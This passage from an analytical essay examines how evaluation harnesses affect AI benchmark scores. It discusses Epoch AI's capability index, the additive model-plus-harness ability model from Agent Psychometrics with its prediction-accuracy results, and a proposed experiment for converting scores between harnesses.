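Suppose a better harness raises a model's score from 50% to 60% on a benchmark with a slope of 1. The model's estimated capability, based on that benchmark alone, would rise by 0.41. The leading models improved by about 0.55 a year, so the harness would look like nine months of progress. Scores on other benchmarks would reduce the error, unless the model also had better harnesses on those. Ho and colleagues checked how their results changed with different benchmarks, a different reference benchmark and a different curve, but they report no such check for harnesses.

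According to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*, the current index also uses each model's highest score across settings such as reasoning effort and hosting company. This is meant to capture the upper end of what each model can do, but a model tested in many settings has more chances of a lucky high score.

Epoch AI corrects for guessing by rescaling scores so that random guessing counts as zero, which turns 62.5% on a four-option test into 50%. This works because every model can gain from guessing in the same way. It doesn't help a model that can't follow the answer format, such as Yi-34B-Chat, whose 15% on GPQA Diamond would become −13%. Epoch AI acknowledges that capability estimates can vary with how models are evaluated, and lists tools for like-for-like testing as future work.

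### Separate scores for the model and the harness

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, do include the harness. They treat an agent's ability as the sum of its model's ability and its harness's ability:

P(success) = σ(model ability + harness ability − task difficulty)

Suppose a model has an ability of 2 and a task has a difficulty of 1.5. The model has a 73% chance of success in a harness with an ability of 0.5, and a 50% chance in one with an ability of −0.5. For a weaker model with an ability of 0, the same switch lowers the chance from 27% to 12%. The switch lowers the chance by 23 percentage points for the first model and 15 for the second, but it lowers the log-odds by 1 for both.

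The formula can therefore correct for a harness that raises or lowers every model's score, even when the effect in percentage points varies. But it always ranks the model with the higher ability first, so it cannot represent two models that swap places between harnesses.

Ge and colleagues combined public results from four coding benchmarks. Few model-harness combinations appear on more than one leaderboard, but many individual models and harnesses do, which links the data across leaderboards. To test the formula, they hid some agents' results and predicted them from the results of the same models in other harnesses and the same harnesses with other models. The table shows the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher predicted probability of success than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would score 0.5.

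| Prediction | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Each task's average success rate | 0.852 | 0.839 |
| Model ability + harness ability | 0.930 | 0.923 |
| Agent's own ability, fitted with the hidden results included | 0.949 | 0.935 |

The sum scores almost as well as a fit that used the answers. But most of its score comes from information about task difficulty, since the first row uses no information about the agent and still scores about 0.85.

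This measure also barely depends on how the two abilities are combined. On SWE-bench Verified, in a related test that hid individual results instead of whole agents, adding the two abilities scored 0.939, while using only the higher or only the lower scored 0.937. These formulas describe very different ways a harness could help a model, so a high score here is weak evidence that the interaction is small. Ge and colleagues also let sensitivity to harness quality vary by model. This didn't improve the predictions, but it wouldn't capture a model that works unusually well with one particular harness.

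The errors in predicted ability are more informative. For 30 hidden agents on SWE-bench Verified, the average error was 0.79 on the log-odds scale, enough to turn a 50% chance of success into 69% or 31%. That is also larger than the 0.66 gap between the first and fourth models in Ge and colleagues' own ranking, although that ranking uses all four benchmarks. Running an agent on about ten randomly chosen tasks gave an equally accurate estimate of its ability, so the prediction saves an evaluator from running roughly ten tasks.

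The data can't always show whether a harness is good in general or just suits the model it was tested with. Of the 72 harnesses in the combined analysis, 46 appear only once, and when a harness is used with a single model, the analysis attributes that model's unusually good results to the harness. Claude Code ranks 65th, partly because Claude Opus 4.5 did better in several other harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0. That is the only one of the four benchmarks with Claude Code results. On CORE-Bench, the same model nearly doubled its score in Claude Code, so a single ability estimate for a harness may not hold across different kinds of task. Ge and colleagues warn that model and harness abilities may stop being independent as developers train more models alongside specialised harnesses.

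### Predicting the missing scores

A conversion is useful only if it can predict scores it wasn't built from. Zhang and colleagues' grid of three models in three harnesses is small enough to test this by hand. The table shows the average error when predicting each of the nine scores from the others.

| Scores used for the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| The same model in the other two harnesses | 5.7 points |
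| The other two models in the same harness | 2.0 points |
| All eight, with a model effect plus a harness effect | 2.6 points |

Adding a harness effect cuts the prediction error from 5.7 points to 2.6, because all three models improve in the richer harnesses. But the prediction is slightly better without the model effect, so knowing how one of these models scored in two harnesses doesn't help predict whether it will beat the others in the third. Nine scores are far too few to be sure of this, but evaluators comparing other closely matched models face the same difficulty.

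The same experiment with ten models and eight harnesses that would show how often models swap places could also settle whether scores can be put on one scale. Evaluators would hide every result for one combination of model and harness, predict its score from the other 79 combinations, and repeat this for each combination. They should report the errors separately for combinations in which the model was trained in that harness, because a shared conversion is most likely to fail there.

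They would then compare the prediction errors with the differences between repeated runs of the same combination. If the errors are no larger than those differences, evaluators can convert scores between those harnesses and compare models that never ran in the same one. If the errors are larger than the gap between two models, evaluators will have to run both in the same harness to find out which does better there.
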